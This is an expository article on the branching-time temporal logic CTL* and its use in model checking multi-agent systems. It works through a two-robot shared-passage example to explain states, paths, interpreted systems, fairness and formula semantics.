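# Specifying and checking multi-agent systems with the branching-time logic CTL*

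## Agents, specifications and branching time

CTL* (read "C-T-L star") is a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system can change over time. The letters stand for "computation tree logic", and the star distinguishes it from CTL, a more limited version. Computer scientists use temporal logics to state what a circuit, a communication protocol or a group of robots must do, precisely enough for a program to check the requirement against a model of the system. CTL* can express that something will happen whatever course events take, or only that it can happen. This difference matters most when several agents act at the same time, because what happens next depends on more than one decision.

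A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment. Jamroga and Penczek, in their lecture notes *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, find no conclusive definition of "agent" in the literature and treat multi-agent systems mainly as a way of thinking and talking about the world. To check a system against a requirement, it is enough to define an agent as a component that chooses actions, and the environment as everything else that influences what happens next. A warehouse robot, a trading program and a person at a keyboard can all be agents in this sense.

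Two robots share a passage wide enough for one. At each step, a robot outside the passage either asks to enter or waits. A lock admits one robot at a time, and if both ask at once, it may admit either. Once inside, a robot crosses and comes out in one step, during which the other cannot enter. In this example, the robots are the agents, and the passage and its lock are part of the environment.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the passage, one requirement is that the two robots are never inside together. This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Another requirement is that a robot that keeps asking to cross eventually crosses, which is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. Leslie Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, sorted the properties that people want to prove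 of programs into these two types. The rules of the passage guarantee the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement, because the lock could admit robot 2 every time both robots ask.

### Testing, proof and model checking

A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and looks at the result. With several agents, this misses many possible behaviours because the order of their steps can vary from run to run. Two agents that take ten steps each, one step at a time, can interleave them in 184,756 different orders. Testing also cannot settle some requirements, however long a test runs. If robot 1 has been asking to enter for an hour without success, the tester cannot tell whether it will get in a minute later or never.

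Model checking replaces the test runs with a computation. An engineer describes the system as a set of situations and possible moves between them, writes the requirement as a formula, and has a program compute whether the formula is true of that model. The result covers every course of events the model allows, including endless ones, and if the requirement fails, the program can often produce a course of events that violates it. The result is still only about the model, so if real robots sometimes stall halfway through the passage but the model has them always cross in one step, a favourable result establishes little about the warehouse.

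The older alternative to testing was proof by hand. In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), Clarke, Emerson and Sistla called that work tedious and argued that a program could replace it for systems with finitely many states. One of their examples resembles the passage. Two processes compete for something that only one may use at a time, and each is either busy elsewhere, trying to get access, or using it. The requirement is that a process trying to get access will inevitably get its turn. The program worked through the formula from its smallest parts upwards, marking each state of the model with the parts true there. It marked every state with the whole requirement for process 1, so process 1 cannot be kept waiting for ever in that model. The program handled models of several hundred states in seconds, and Clarke, Emerson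 and Sistla expected the method to be useful up to a few thousand. Later techniques can handle far larger models.

### States, paths and the computation tree

A state is a snapshot of the system that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. Lamport requires that a model's future depend only on its current state, not on how the system reached it. The passage needs three states: empty, robot 1 inside, and robot 2 inside. How much a state must record depends on the rules. If the lock made the robots take turns, the model would need two empty states, one for each robot's turn, because knowing that the passage is empty would not be enough to tell which robot could enter next.

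A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state may follow the one before. One path through the passage model alternates for ever between "empty" and "robot 2 inside"; on another the passage stays empty because both robots always wait. A system that halts fits the same scheme if its last state repeats without end. The computation tree collects all the paths from one state and branches wherever the next state is open:

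```
State                     Next state may be
s0  passage empty         s0, s1 or s2
s1  robot 1 inside        s0
s2  robot 2 inside        s0

Computation tree from s0

s0 ─┬─ s0 ─┬─ s0 ...
    │      ├─ s1 ...
    │      └─ s2 ...
    ├─ s1 ─── s0 ...
    └─ s2 ─── s0 ...
```

The model has three states, but the tree is infinite because the same states recur at ever greater depth. A fork in the tree means only that more than one state can come next. At s0, the robots' decisions and the lock's behaviour both affect which branch is taken, but the tree does not show which of them determined it.

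### One future or several

Two passengers hold tickets for the same train. One ticket is refundable until departure and the other is not. Both passengers board, and the same things happen to both from purchase to arrival. Before departure, it is true of the first passenger, but not the second, that she can still cancel for a refund. This claim is about a course of events that never happens, so no one could tell from a complete record of the actual journey whether it was true.

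In linear-time logic, each moment has a single future, the one that will actually occur, and formulas describe what happens along it, whereas branching-time logic includes all the futures still open at each moment. In branching time, the sentence about the ticket means that from every state in the tree before departure, at least one path leads to a refund.

Simple words can change meaning between the linear and branching views of time. In a later note on *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* (1980), Lamport recalled a seminar at Stanford in the late 1970s at which the participants kept confusing the two views. "It doesn't always rain" ordinarily means that the rain will stop at some point in the one future that will occur, whereas "The program doesn't always produce the right answer" means that the program might produce a wrong answer in one of several possible futures. The paper's title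 refers to the same difference. In linear time, "not never" and "sometime" both mean that something will be true at some time. On Lamport's branching reading, "sometime" means at some time in every possible future, while "not never" means at some time in at least one possible future.

### Six operators in plain words

CTL* has four main operators that describe a single path and two that indicate which paths a claim covers. The examples below use three basic facts about the passage: "empty", "in1" (robot 1 is inside) and "in2" (robot 2 is inside). "From now on" includes the present state.

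| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | at the next state | X empty: one step from now the passage is empty. True of every path that starts with a robot inside. |
| F | at some state from now on | F in1: robot 1 is inside now or will be later. |
| G | at every state from now on | G empty: the passage stays empty for ever. True of the path on which both robots always wait. |
| U | until | (not in2) U in1: robot 2 stays out until robot 1 is inside, and robot 1 does get inside. |
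| E | on some path from here | EF in1: there is a way for events to go on which robot 1 gets inside. |
| A | on all paths from here | AG not (in1 and in2): whatever happens, the robots are never inside together. |

A formula built with X, F, G or U describes a path, so it may be true on some paths from a state and false on others. Putting E ("on some path") or A ("on every path") in front makes it a formula about the state. When the passage is empty, EF in1 is true because robot 1 may enter at the next step. AF in1 is false because on some paths robot 1 never enters: both robots may wait forever, or robot 2 may go first every time. Jamroga and Penczek give a similar example in which two robots push a carriage from opposite sides. The carriage can reach a certain position but might not, because the robots might never push it that way. An engineer who considers such endless delays unrealistic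 can add a fairness condition to exclude those paths.

The operators can also be nested. AG EF in1 means that from every state on every path, some path leads to a state where robot 1 is inside. However often robot 2 has gone first, robot 1 can still get in. The formula is true in the model because robot 1 can enter the empty passage in one step, and if robot 2 is inside, robot 1 can enter after it comes out. Unlike AF in1, AG EF in1 doesn't guarantee that robot 1 ever enters, since robot 1 could wait forever even though it can always still get in.

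### From tense logic to agents

Branching time goes back to a question Aristotle discussed, whether "there will be a sea-fight tomorrow" already has a truth value today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) credits Arthur Prior with founding temporal logic. Prior took up such problems in the 1950s, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior* says he got the idea of using branching time from the young Saul Kripke. He worked out two branching logics. In the one he named after William of Ockham, a statement about the future is true or false relative to one chosen course of events. In the one he named after Charles Sanders Peirce, "it will be" means "it will be on every course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats CTL* as the computational variant of the Ockhamist logic and CTL as that of the Peircean one.

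Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to the study of programs in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on correctness dealt mostly with programs that read an input, compute and stop, so a correct program was one that stopped with the right output. An operating system, however, is meant to keep running. For such programs Pnueli proposed two central notions, invariance (a property holds throughout every execution) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another will eventually follow). One example he gave was the requirement that an operating system grant every incoming request. He modelled a system as a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. He noted that this model also covers programs that drive robots, as well as engineering and biological systems, provided they change in discrete steps.

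Pnueli's logic used linear time. In a 1980 paper, Lamport interpreted the same set of formulas in both linear and branching time and proved that each interpretation can express things the other cannot. He recommended linear time for concurrent programs (programs whose parts run side by side) and branching time for nondeterministic ones.

*Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982), first presented at a workshop in 1981, introduced CTL, in which every temporal operator must directly follow an E or an A. This restriction makes checking fast, which gave the branching side a practical argument of its own. According to the Computer Aided Verification conference's *In Memoriam* for Emerson, the same paper introduced the term "model checking", almost by accident.

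In *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, presented in 1983 and published in a journal in 1986, Emerson and Halpern removed the restriction with CTL*, which lets E or A stand in front of any combination of path operators and so contains both of Lamport's interpretations. They accepted his proofs but rejected his conclusion, arguing that he had compared two particular logics and could not generalise from them to linear and branching time as such. They considered linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where the aim is to show that something holds on all paths, but branching time necessary when a specification has to guarantee that alternatives exist. Their example was a process that serves a keyboard. It must be possible for the process to wait for ever because nobody types, and also possible for a character to arrive. A design in which a character always arrives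 would satisfy the linear-time requirement that the process either waits for ever or eventually receives something, even though the process could never wait for ever.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, extended a logic of the CTL* type with operators for an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They wrote "optional" and "inevitable" in place of E and A. For example, it is optional that John will eventually visit London, and inevitable that the world will eventually come to an end. They also gave the branches a new interpretation, as the options open to the agent. Separate labels mark whether an attempted action succeeds or fails, which the environment determines. The logic can thus distinguish a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails from one who succeeds and from one who never tries.

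The 1991 formalism covered the actions of a single agent, one at a time, so it could not yet describe two robots requesting the same passage at the same moment. Rao and Georgeff indicated that parallel actions would require labels recording which agent performs which event. More recently, La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, developed a checking algorithm for a branching-time logic with belief, desire and intention.

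## From the agents' local rules to one structure of states and paths

The passage with a lock has only three states and five possible moves, so a person can write them down directly. With more agents, the list soon becomes too long to write without mistakes. Engineers therefore describe each agent separately, and a program combines the descriptions into one Kripke structure. This consists of a set of states, a relation that links each state to the states that may follow it, and a label for each state that lists the basic facts true there. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the same definition for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, where states are also called possible worlds.

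### Describing the agents one at a time

The separate descriptions are usually written as an interpreted system. *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL\*K Specifications* (Kong and Lomuscio, 2017) defines this as agents and an environment, each with its own local states, actions, protocol and transition function, together with a set of initial states and a valuation. The example is again the passage, but it no longer has a lock, and a robot inside may now stay there for any number of steps.

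At each step, each robot either stays where it is or moves. If both are outside and exactly one moves, that robot enters. If both move, they block each other in the doorway and nothing changes. A robot inside can stay or leave, and in either case the other cannot enter during that step. Written as an interpreted system, the rules look like this:

| Component | Meaning | In the passage example |
|---|---|---|
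| Local states Lᵢ | the situations agent i can be in | out, in |
| Actions Actᵢ | everything agent i can ever do | stay out, move in, stay in, move out |
| Protocol Pᵢ | the actions open to agent i in each local state, always at least one | when out: stay out or move in; when in: stay in or move out |
| Transition function τᵢ | agent i's next local state, given its present one and everyone's actions | a robot that is out goes in if it moves in and the other stays out; a robot that is in goes out if it moves out; otherwise nothing changes |
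| Initial states I | where the system can start | both out |
| Valuation h | the combinations of local states in which each basic fact is true | "in1" wherever robot 1 is in, "in2" wherever robot 2 is in, "empty" where both are out |

The table has separate actions for staying outside and staying inside because of the form of the transition function:

```
τᵢ : Lᵢ × Act₁ × ... × Actₙ × Actₑ → Lᵢ
```

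Here n is the number of agents and e is the environment. The function's inputs are the agent's own local state and all the actions taken in that step, but not the other agents' local states. If "stay" were a single action, robot 1's function would receive the same input whether robot 2 waits outside or stands in the passage, so it would have to let robot 1 in both times or neither time. With separate actions for staying out and staying in the passage, a robot enters exactly when its action is to move in and the other's is to stay out.

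The function gives only one result for each local state and combination of actions, so the future can branch only where a protocol allows an agent or the environment more than one action. The old lock could admit either robot when both asked, so an interpreted system of that version would need an environment with two actions, "admit robot 1" and "admit robot 2". In the new version, the environment needs only one local state and one action, so the rest of the example leaves it out.

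### Combining the descriptions

A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. Two robots with two local states each give four combinations. To find which can occur, a program starts from the initial states, here the single state in which both robots are out. For each state, it lists every joint action (one action per agent) that the protocols permit. It then applies the local transition functions to each joint action, and the resulting local states form the next global state. If that state is new, the program adds it to the states found and repeats the process from there. With finitely many global states, the search must end.

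From the state with both robots out, the program finds two new states, one with robot 1 in and one with robot 2 in. From those two it finds nothing further. The names s0, s1 and s2 stand for the same states as before, and each entry gives the state that follows:

| Present state | Both stay | Only robot 1 moves | Only robot 2 moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (both out) | s0 | s1 | s2 | s0 |
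| s1 (robot 1 in) | s1 | s0 | s1 | s0 |
| s2 (robot 2 in) | s2 | s2 | s0 | s0 |

The Kripke structure has an arrow from one state to another whenever at least one permitted joint action leads there. Its labels come straight from the valuation:

```
State                 Next state may be    Facts true there
s0  both out          s0, s1 or s2         empty
s1  robot 1 in        s1 or s0             in1
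s2  robot 2 in        s2 or s0             in2
```

From here on, "the passage example" refers to this three-state structure. No protocol is ever empty, so every state has at least one successor and any finite course of events can continue forever. Unlike in the version with a lock, s1 and s2 each have an arrow back to themselves. Robot 1 can now also fail to get through because robot 2 goes in and never comes out.

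The fourth combination, with both robots in, is missing from the structure because no other state leads to it. The transition functions still define what would follow from it: if both robots moved out, for instance, the next state would be s0. When both robots are out, each can enter only if the other stays out, so they cannot both enter. When one is in, its protocol contains only "stay in" and "move out", but the robot outside can enter only if the other chooses "stay out". The safety requirement that the robots are never inside together therefore follows from their rules and the starting state.

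Leaving out unreachable combinations can make a model much smaller. Ten robots under the same rule have 1,024 combinations of local states, but at most one robot can be inside, so only eleven combinations can occur. In most systems, though, the number of reachable states still grows very quickly as agents are added.

### Acting at once or taking turns

In an interpreted system, all agents act in every step, so only one order of steps is possible. In many models of concurrent programs, one component takes a step while the others do nothing, and any component may go next. This is called interleaving, and it makes the order of steps vary from run to run.

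An interpreted system can also represent turn-taking. The environment gets one action for each agent, meaning "it is agent i's turn", and the transition functions leave every other agent's local state unchanged. For the passage, this gives the same Kripke structure, with the same three states and seven arrows. From s0, the robot whose turn it is can stay out or go in. From s1, robot 1 can stay or leave on its turn, while robot 2 can't change the state on its turn.

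This agreement depends on the rule that robots block each other. Suppose instead that the doorway is wide, and a robot's attempt to enter succeeds whenever the passage was empty at the start of the step. If the robots take turns, the second always finds the passage occupied and stays out, but if they act at once, both can find it empty and enter. The requirement that they are never inside together then holds in the turn-taking model but fails in the simultaneous one. An engineer who models two independently driven robots as taking turns could therefore verify the requirement even though the real robots can collide.

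A problem with turn-taking is that robot 2 may get a thousand turns in a row, or all of them, while robot 1 gets none. Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, explain that fairness conditions stand in for details that the model omits. These details are how the scheduler chooses which process runs next when processes share one processor, or how fast the processors run when each process has its own.

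### What the arrows leave out

The table of joint actions for the passage has twelve entries, but the Kripke structure has only seven arrows, because several joint actions can lead to the same next state. Jamroga and Penczek distinguish models that keep a separate relation for each action from models in which all transitions are "collapsed" into one relation. CTL* uses the collapsed kind, so the computation tree does not show whose action caused a step.

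The arrow from s0 back to itself covers both the step in which the two robots stay out and the step in which both try to enter and block each other. On the path that remains in s0 forever, the robots may be idle or jammed in the doorway, and whoever runs the warehouse would want to know which. No CTL* formula about "empty", "in1" and "in2" can distinguish the two cases, because the sequence of states and labels is the same in both. Similarly, Jamroga and Penczek's carriage stays put both when the two robots push equally hard and when neither pushes.

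If the difference matters, the modeller can store it in the state. Splitting s0 into "empty" and "empty, and both robots have just blocked each other" gives a four-state structure in which a formula can mention the jam. Kong and Lomuscio do something similar in an example where trains on looping tracks share a tunnel with room for one. A controller signals to each train whether it may proceed. A train may also develop a fault, modelled as a "break" action that makes it skip its turn and remain in its current state. So that formulas can refer to faults, Kong and Lomuscio add a basic fact for each train that is true whenever the train performed the break action in the previous step.

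Even if the structure stores the actions, it does not show who had a choice. A central controller could decide at each step which robot goes in, stays or leaves, with the robots only carrying out its orders. This could produce the same seven arrows although neither robot decides anything, so the structure alone does not determine what an agent can bring about.

### Which sets of paths a transition relation can produce

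Interpreted systems can also be defined as sets of runs. In the version that Jamroga and Penczek describe, a run assigns a global state to each of the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. The runs don't have to follow a fixed set of transitions. This matters for CTL* formulas because E and A range over the paths in the set.

Emerson and Halpern call a set of infinite paths R-generable if, for some relation R between states, it contains exactly the infinite sequences in which R relates each state to the next. They name three conditions that every such set satisfies.

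A set of paths is suffix closed if removing the first state of any path in the set leaves a path that is also in the set. The set of all passage paths that start in s0 is not suffix closed, because removing the first state of s0, s1, s0, ... leaves a path that starts in s1.

Lamport required suffix closure to ensure that a program's future depends only on its current state. Emerson and Halpern objected that this is not enough, and added fusion closure. It requires that if two paths in the set pass through the same state, then following the first path up to that state and the second from there on also gives a path in the set. Consider a lock that makes the robots take turns, in a model that records only s0, s1 and s2. One path is s0, s1, s0, s2, s0, s1, and so on. Following it to its third state, s0, and then continuing as it did from its first s0 gives s0, s1, s0, s1. Robot 1 then enters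 twice in a row, which the lock forbids. The set of turn-taking paths is suffix closed but not fusion closed, so a model of this lock needs two empty states.

Without fusion closure, simple reasoning about possibility can fail. Emerson and Halpern point out that a formula such as EF EF p ∧ ¬EF p can then be true, meaning that it is possible to reach a state from which p can be reached, yet impossible to reach p.

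The third condition, limit closure, requires the set to contain an infinite sequence whenever every finite beginning of that sequence is also the beginning of some path in the set. An infinite sequence outside the set must therefore have a finite beginning that no path in the set shares.

Emerson proved in *Alternative semantics for temporal logics* (1983) that a set of infinite paths is R-generable exactly when it is suffix, fusion and limit closed. The three closures follow easily if a relation R generates the set. Removing a path's first state or joining two paths at a shared state adds no step outside R, and each step of a limit path already occurs in one of the paths that approximate it.

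The other direction uses all three conditions. Let R contain a step from s to t whenever t comes directly after s on some path in the set. Every path in the set then follows R, and we must show that every sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, ... that follows R is in the set. Because the step from s₀ to s₁ is in R, it occurs on a path in the set, and suffix closure gives a path in the set that begins with s₀, s₁. In the same way, some path in the set begins with s₁, s₂. Fusion closure joins the two at s₁, so the set contains a path that begins with s₀, s₁, s₂. Repeating this argument gives, for every n, a path in the set that agrees with the sequence up to sₙ. By limit closure, the whole sequence is in the set.

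### Fair paths

Suppose robot 1 has deliveries to make all day, so an engineer wants to consider only the paths on which it enters the passage again and again without end. This set of fair paths is suffix closed, because deleting a state from the beginning does not affect what happens infinitely often. It is also fusion closed, because the joined path ends like a fair one. But it is not limit closed:

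```
s0 s1 s0 s1 s0 s1 ...           fair
s0 s0 s1 s0 s1 s0 ...           fair
s0 s0 s0 s1 s0 s1 ...           fair
...
s0 s0 s0 s0 s0 s0 ...           the limit: robot 1 never enters
```

In each path before the last, robot 1 goes in one step later than in the path above, and all of these paths are fair. The last path is unfair, even though every finite beginning of it is also the beginning of a fair path. By Emerson's theorem, no set of arrows between s0, s1 and s2 produces exactly the fair paths.

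Adding more states, as in the turn-taking case, does not help as long as their number is finite. If the paths of a structure with a hundred states, each labelled with one of the three passage facts, matched the fair ones, one path would have to stay "empty" for more than a hundred states before robot 1 enters. Some state must repeat in that stretch, so the structure also has a path that loops forever with the passage always empty.

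For this reason, some definitions of a branching-time model do not require limit closure. To compare logics of concurrent programs, Emerson and Halpern accept both path sets generated by a relation and path sets that are only suffix and fusion closed. *On the Expressive Power of the Normal Form for Branching-Time Temporal Logics* (2022) describes suffix and fusion closure as the natural requirements for trees that model distributed systems.

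The limit problem also affects real schedulers. Alur and Henzinger treat a fairness requirement as a set of acceptable schedules, and a scheduler as a program whose computations all lie within that set. The set of any program's computations is a safety property, which in their sense means that it is limit closed. A fair scheduler therefore produces only some of the fair paths.

"Finitary Fairness" argues that ordinary fairness is often weaker than it needs to be, and proposes a stricter version, finitary fairness. This version requires that each run have some bound k, unknown in advance, such that no possible step is postponed more than k times in a row. If robot 1 waits outside for one step, then two, then three, and so on, it still enters infinitely often, but its waits have no bound.

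If the engineer does know the bound, arrows are enough. Suppose that the passage starts empty and robot 1 is never outside for more than three states in a row. Five states then generate exactly the right paths. They are s1, one copy of s2, and three copies of s0 that record whether this is the first, second or third state in a row with robot 1 outside. One copy of s2 is enough because robot 2 needs one step to enter and another to leave before robot 1 has to enter.

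When no bound is known, engineers usually leave the arrows unchanged and state the fairness condition separately. *Modalities for Model Checking* (Emerson and Lei, 1985) does this by restricting E and A to fair paths. CTL* can also express the condition in the formula itself.

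## How state formulas and path formulas are evaluated

CTL* has state formulas, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a path. For example, "robot 1 can still enter the passage" is a claim about a state, and "robot 1 enters the passage again and again" is a claim about a path. The two kinds of formula are defined in terms of each other, because a claim about a state may concern the paths that leave it, and a claim about a path may concern the states along it.

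### The grammar

In the grammar below, φ stands for a state formula, ψ for a path formula and p for a basic fact. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

```
State formulas   φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | E ψ
Path formulas    ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ
```

Kong and Lomuscio use this short form and add knowledge operators to the first line. The formulas of CTL* are the state formulas, and path formulas appear only as parts of them.

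For example, "in1" and "empty" are basic facts and therefore state formulas. Every state formula is also a path formula, so X in1 and XX empty are path formulas. Their conjunction, X in1 ∧ XX empty, is true of a path on which robot 1 is inside after one step and the passage is empty after two. E(X in1 ∧ XX empty) is a state formula, which is true if some path from the current state satisfies the conjunction. It can be part of a longer path formula, which can itself be preceded by E, and so on to any depth.

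### The clauses

The meaning of a formula comes from a list of clauses, one for each way of building it. They all refer to some fixed Kripke structure. We write s ⊨ φ if φ is true at the state s, and π ⊨ ψ if ψ is true on the path π. The states of π are π(0), π(1), π(2) and so on, and π≥i is the part of the path that starts at π(i). These are the clauses for state formulas:

| Clause | In plain words |
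|---|---|
| s ⊨ true, for every s | "True" is true at every state. |
| s ⊨ p exactly when the label of s contains p | A basic fact is true where the model lists it. |
| s ⊨ ¬φ exactly when s ⊨ φ does not hold | "Not φ" is true at the states where φ is false. |
| s ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ exactly when s ⊨ φ₁ and s ⊨ φ₂ | Both parts must be true at the same state. |
| s ⊨ E ψ exactly when π ⊨ ψ for some path π with π(0) = s | At least one path from here makes ψ true. |

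And these are the clauses for path formulas:

| Clause | In plain words |
|---|---|
| π ⊨ φ exactly when π(0) ⊨ φ, if φ is a state formula | A state formula is true on a path if it is true at the path's first state. |
| π ⊨ ¬ψ exactly when π ⊨ ψ does not hold | "Not ψ" is true on the paths where ψ is false. |
| π ⊨ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ exactly when π ⊨ ψ₁ and π ⊨ ψ₂ | Both parts must be true on the same path. |
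| π ⊨ X ψ exactly when π≥1 ⊨ ψ | ψ is true of the path that starts one step later. |
| π ⊨ ψ₁ U ψ₂ exactly when there is a j ≥ 0 with π≥j ⊨ ψ₂, and π≥i ⊨ ψ₁ for every i with 0 ≤ i < j | ψ₂ is true at some point, and ψ₁ is true at every point before it. |

The clause for U is the longest, and the formula (¬in2) U in1 illustrates it. On a path that begins s0, s1, the formula is true with j = 1, because robot 1 is inside at position 1 and robot 2 is outside at position 0. On a path that begins s0, s2, s0, s1, it is false, because robot 2 enters before robot 1 does. It is also false on the path that stays in s0 for ever. Robot 2 stays outside on that path, but robot 1 never enters, so no suitable j exists.

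Each clause defines a formula in terms of its smaller parts, so evaluation always ends at atomic propositions. Only the clause for E depends on which paths the model allows. Emerson and Halpern define path formulas over all sequences of states and restrict only the path quantifiers to the paths of the model. A fairness condition therefore changes the range of E but not the meaning of X and U.

### Deriving A, F and G

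The grammar leaves out A, F, G, ∨ ("or") and → ("if ... then") because the other operators can define them.

```
ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂   =  ¬(¬ψ₁ ∧ ¬ψ₂)
ψ₁ → ψ₂   =  ¬ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂
F ψ        =  true U ψ
G ψ        =  ¬F ¬ψ
A ψ        =  ¬E ¬ψ
```

The formula true U ψ means "eventually ψ". Its left side always holds, so the clause for U requires only that ψ be true of the suffix π≥j for some position j. Since j may be 0, "eventually" includes the present. G ψ means that ψ is true of every suffix of the path, and A ψ means that ψ is true of every path from the current state.

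The definitions make AG φ equivalent to ¬EF ¬φ, so φ is true at every state on every path exactly when no path leads to a state where φ is false. One path to such a state is therefore enough to refute AG φ.

GF ψ means that ψ is true infinitely often. For every position on the path, there is a position at or after it where ψ is true. FG ψ means that from some position on, ψ stays true. On the path that alternates between s0 and s1, GF in1 is true and FG in1 is false.

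### From a path to a state and back

A state formula holds on a path exactly when it holds at the path's first state. The formula Eφ holds at a state exactly when φ holds on some path that starts there. When an E occurs inside a path formula, its value therefore depends on all the paths that start at the current state, not only on the path being followed.

The formula G EF in1 is true on the path that stays in s0. The operator G requires EF in1 to be true at every position on that path. EF in1 is a state formula, so its truth at each position depends only on the state there, which is always s0. It is true in s0 because a different path from s0 leads to a state where robot 1 is inside.

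*Automaton-based Characterisations of First Order Logic over Infinite Trees* (2026) calls this the forgetful reading of E, since it erases the path by which the evaluation reached the current state. Some logics keep that path, which makes a difference if they have operators for the past. Suppose robot 2 has just come out and the passage is empty. "On some path, robot 2 was inside earlier" is true if E keeps the history, but false on the forgetful reading, because the new path starts now and has no earlier states.

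CTL* has no past operators, so in ordinary models the truth of a formula does not depend on the part of the path already travelled. Emerson and Halpern showed this by comparing CTL* with MPL, an earlier logic by Abrahamson that evaluates formulas relative to both a path and the part of it already travelled. If the set of paths is suffix closed and fusion closed, the part already travelled can be dropped without changing the truth of any formula.

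Some presentations do not separate state formulas from path formulas. Goranko's *Introduction to Temporal Logics for Specification and Verification* (2009) evaluates every formula on a path, and A ψ is true on a path if ψ is true on all paths with the same first state. Lecture slides from ENS Paris-Saclay define a state formula semantically, as any formula whose truth depends only on the current state. Emerson and Halpern knew that merging the two kinds of formula would make the definitions slightly shorter, but they considered the difference between claims about states and claims about paths important enough to keep.

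Goranko also warns that, in either presentation, replacing a basic fact with a path formula can make a valid formula invalid. A formula is valid if it is true in every model. For any basic fact p, p → A p is valid, because all paths from a state share that state and hence its basic facts. But G empty → AG empty is not valid. On the path that stays in s0, G empty is true, but AG empty is false because another path from s0 leads to s1.

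### Five formulas at s0

The evaluations below start at state s0 of the passage example. From s0, the system can stay there, move to s1 (robot 1 inside) or move to s2 (robot 2 inside).

The safety requirement AG ¬(in1 ∧ in2) is true unless some path leads to a state where in1 ∧ in2 is true. The label of s0 contains neither in1 nor in2, the label of s1 lacks in2, and the label of s2 lacks in1. No state satisfies in1 ∧ in2, so the formula is true.

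EF in1 is true at s0 if F in1 is true on at least one path starting there. Let π be the path s0, s1, s1, s1 and so on. The rest of the path from position 1, written π≥1, begins with s1, whose label contains in1, so in1 is true on π≥1. Hence F in1 is true on π, and EF in1 is true at s0.

Replacing E with A gives AF in1, which is false at a state if F in1 is false on at least one path from that state. AF in1 is false at s0 because in1 is never true on the path s0, s0, s0, ..., where every position is labelled "empty". It is true at s1, because robot 1 is already inside, and false at s2, because robot 2 may stay inside for ever.

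AG EF in1 contains one state formula within another, so the evaluation starts with the inner one and determines where EF in1 is true:

- At s0, it is true because s1 can come next.
- At s1, it is true at once, with j = 0.
- At s2, it is true because of the path s2, s0, s1, and so on, with j = 2.

EF in1 is true at all three states. Every path contains only these states, so G EF in1 is true on every path, and AG EF in1 is true at s0.

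E(GF in1 ∧ GF in2) means that on some path each robot is inside infinitely often. One such path repeats s0, s1, s0, s2 forever. Robot 1 is inside at positions 1, 5, 9 and so on, and robot 2 at positions 3, 7, 11 and so on. From any position, each robot is inside within three steps, so GF in1 and GF in2 are both true on this path and the formula is true at s0.

The formula E(FG in1 ∧ FG in2) means that on some path, robot 1 eventually stays inside forever and so does robot 2. The brackets require a single path to satisfy both parts. No path can settle in both s1 and s2, so the formula is false. But EFG in1 ∧ EFG in2 is true, because a different path can satisfy each part.

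### Always possible, yet never happening

AG EF in1 and EG ¬in1 are both true at s0. The path that stays in s0 forever never reaches s1, but EF in1 is true at every position on it because another path leads from there to s1. The formula EG(¬in1 ∧ EF in1) combines these two facts. It means that on some path robot 1 is always outside and could always still get in.

Baier and Katoen, in textbook pages reproduced in Farzan's *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (2020), read EF p as "p holds potentially" and AF p as "p is inevitable". They use AG EF start for the requirement that a system can always return to its initial state. A system that satisfies this formula may still never return. To guarantee a return, the specification needs AX AF start, because AF start alone is already true in the initial state. AG AF start requires the system to return again and again.

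If AG EF p is true, so is E GF p, meaning that on some path p is true infinitely often. Goranko lists this implication among the valid formulas of CTL* and calls it Burgess's formula. It is valid because AG EF p guarantees a path from the current state to one where p is true. One step later, the state reached still satisfies EF p, so a further path leads to p again, and this can be repeated without end. In the passage example, this gives a path on which robot 1 is inside infinitely often.

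This construction assembles an infinite path from finite stretches, so it needs the set of paths to be limit closed. Suppose an engineer admits only the paths on which robot 1 is inside at finitely many positions. AG EF in1 is still true, since from any state robot 1 can go in, come out and stay out. But E GF in1 is false, because robot 1 is not inside infinitely often on any admitted path.

The implication also fails if "always possible" is weakened to "possible all along some path". Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give a three-state counterexample, which also works for a passage that collapses for good after robot 1's first crossing. Robot 1 can wait outside forever and could still go in at any moment, so EG EF in1 is true. E GF in1 is false because robot 1 is inside at most once on any path.

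### Two common errors

People often misread temporal formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* draws on five sets of survey data collected over three years and finds mistakes "even among experts". The surveys concerned linear-time formulas, which do not contain the path quantifiers E and A, so they do not show how often people misplace those quantifiers.

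One error is to move A inside an "or". On any path, either p is true at some position or it is false at all of them. The path formula F p ∨ G ¬p is therefore true on every path, and A(F p ∨ G ¬p) is valid. The similar AF p ∨ AG ¬p is not. With in1 for p, it is false at s0:

- AF in1 is false because of the path that stays in s0.
- AG ¬in1 is false because of any path that goes from s0 to s1.

When A applies to a whole "or", different paths may satisfy different parts of it. When each part has its own A, all paths must satisfy the same part. In general, according to the slides from RWTH Aachen, A distributes over "and" but not over "or", and E distributes over "or" but not over "and".

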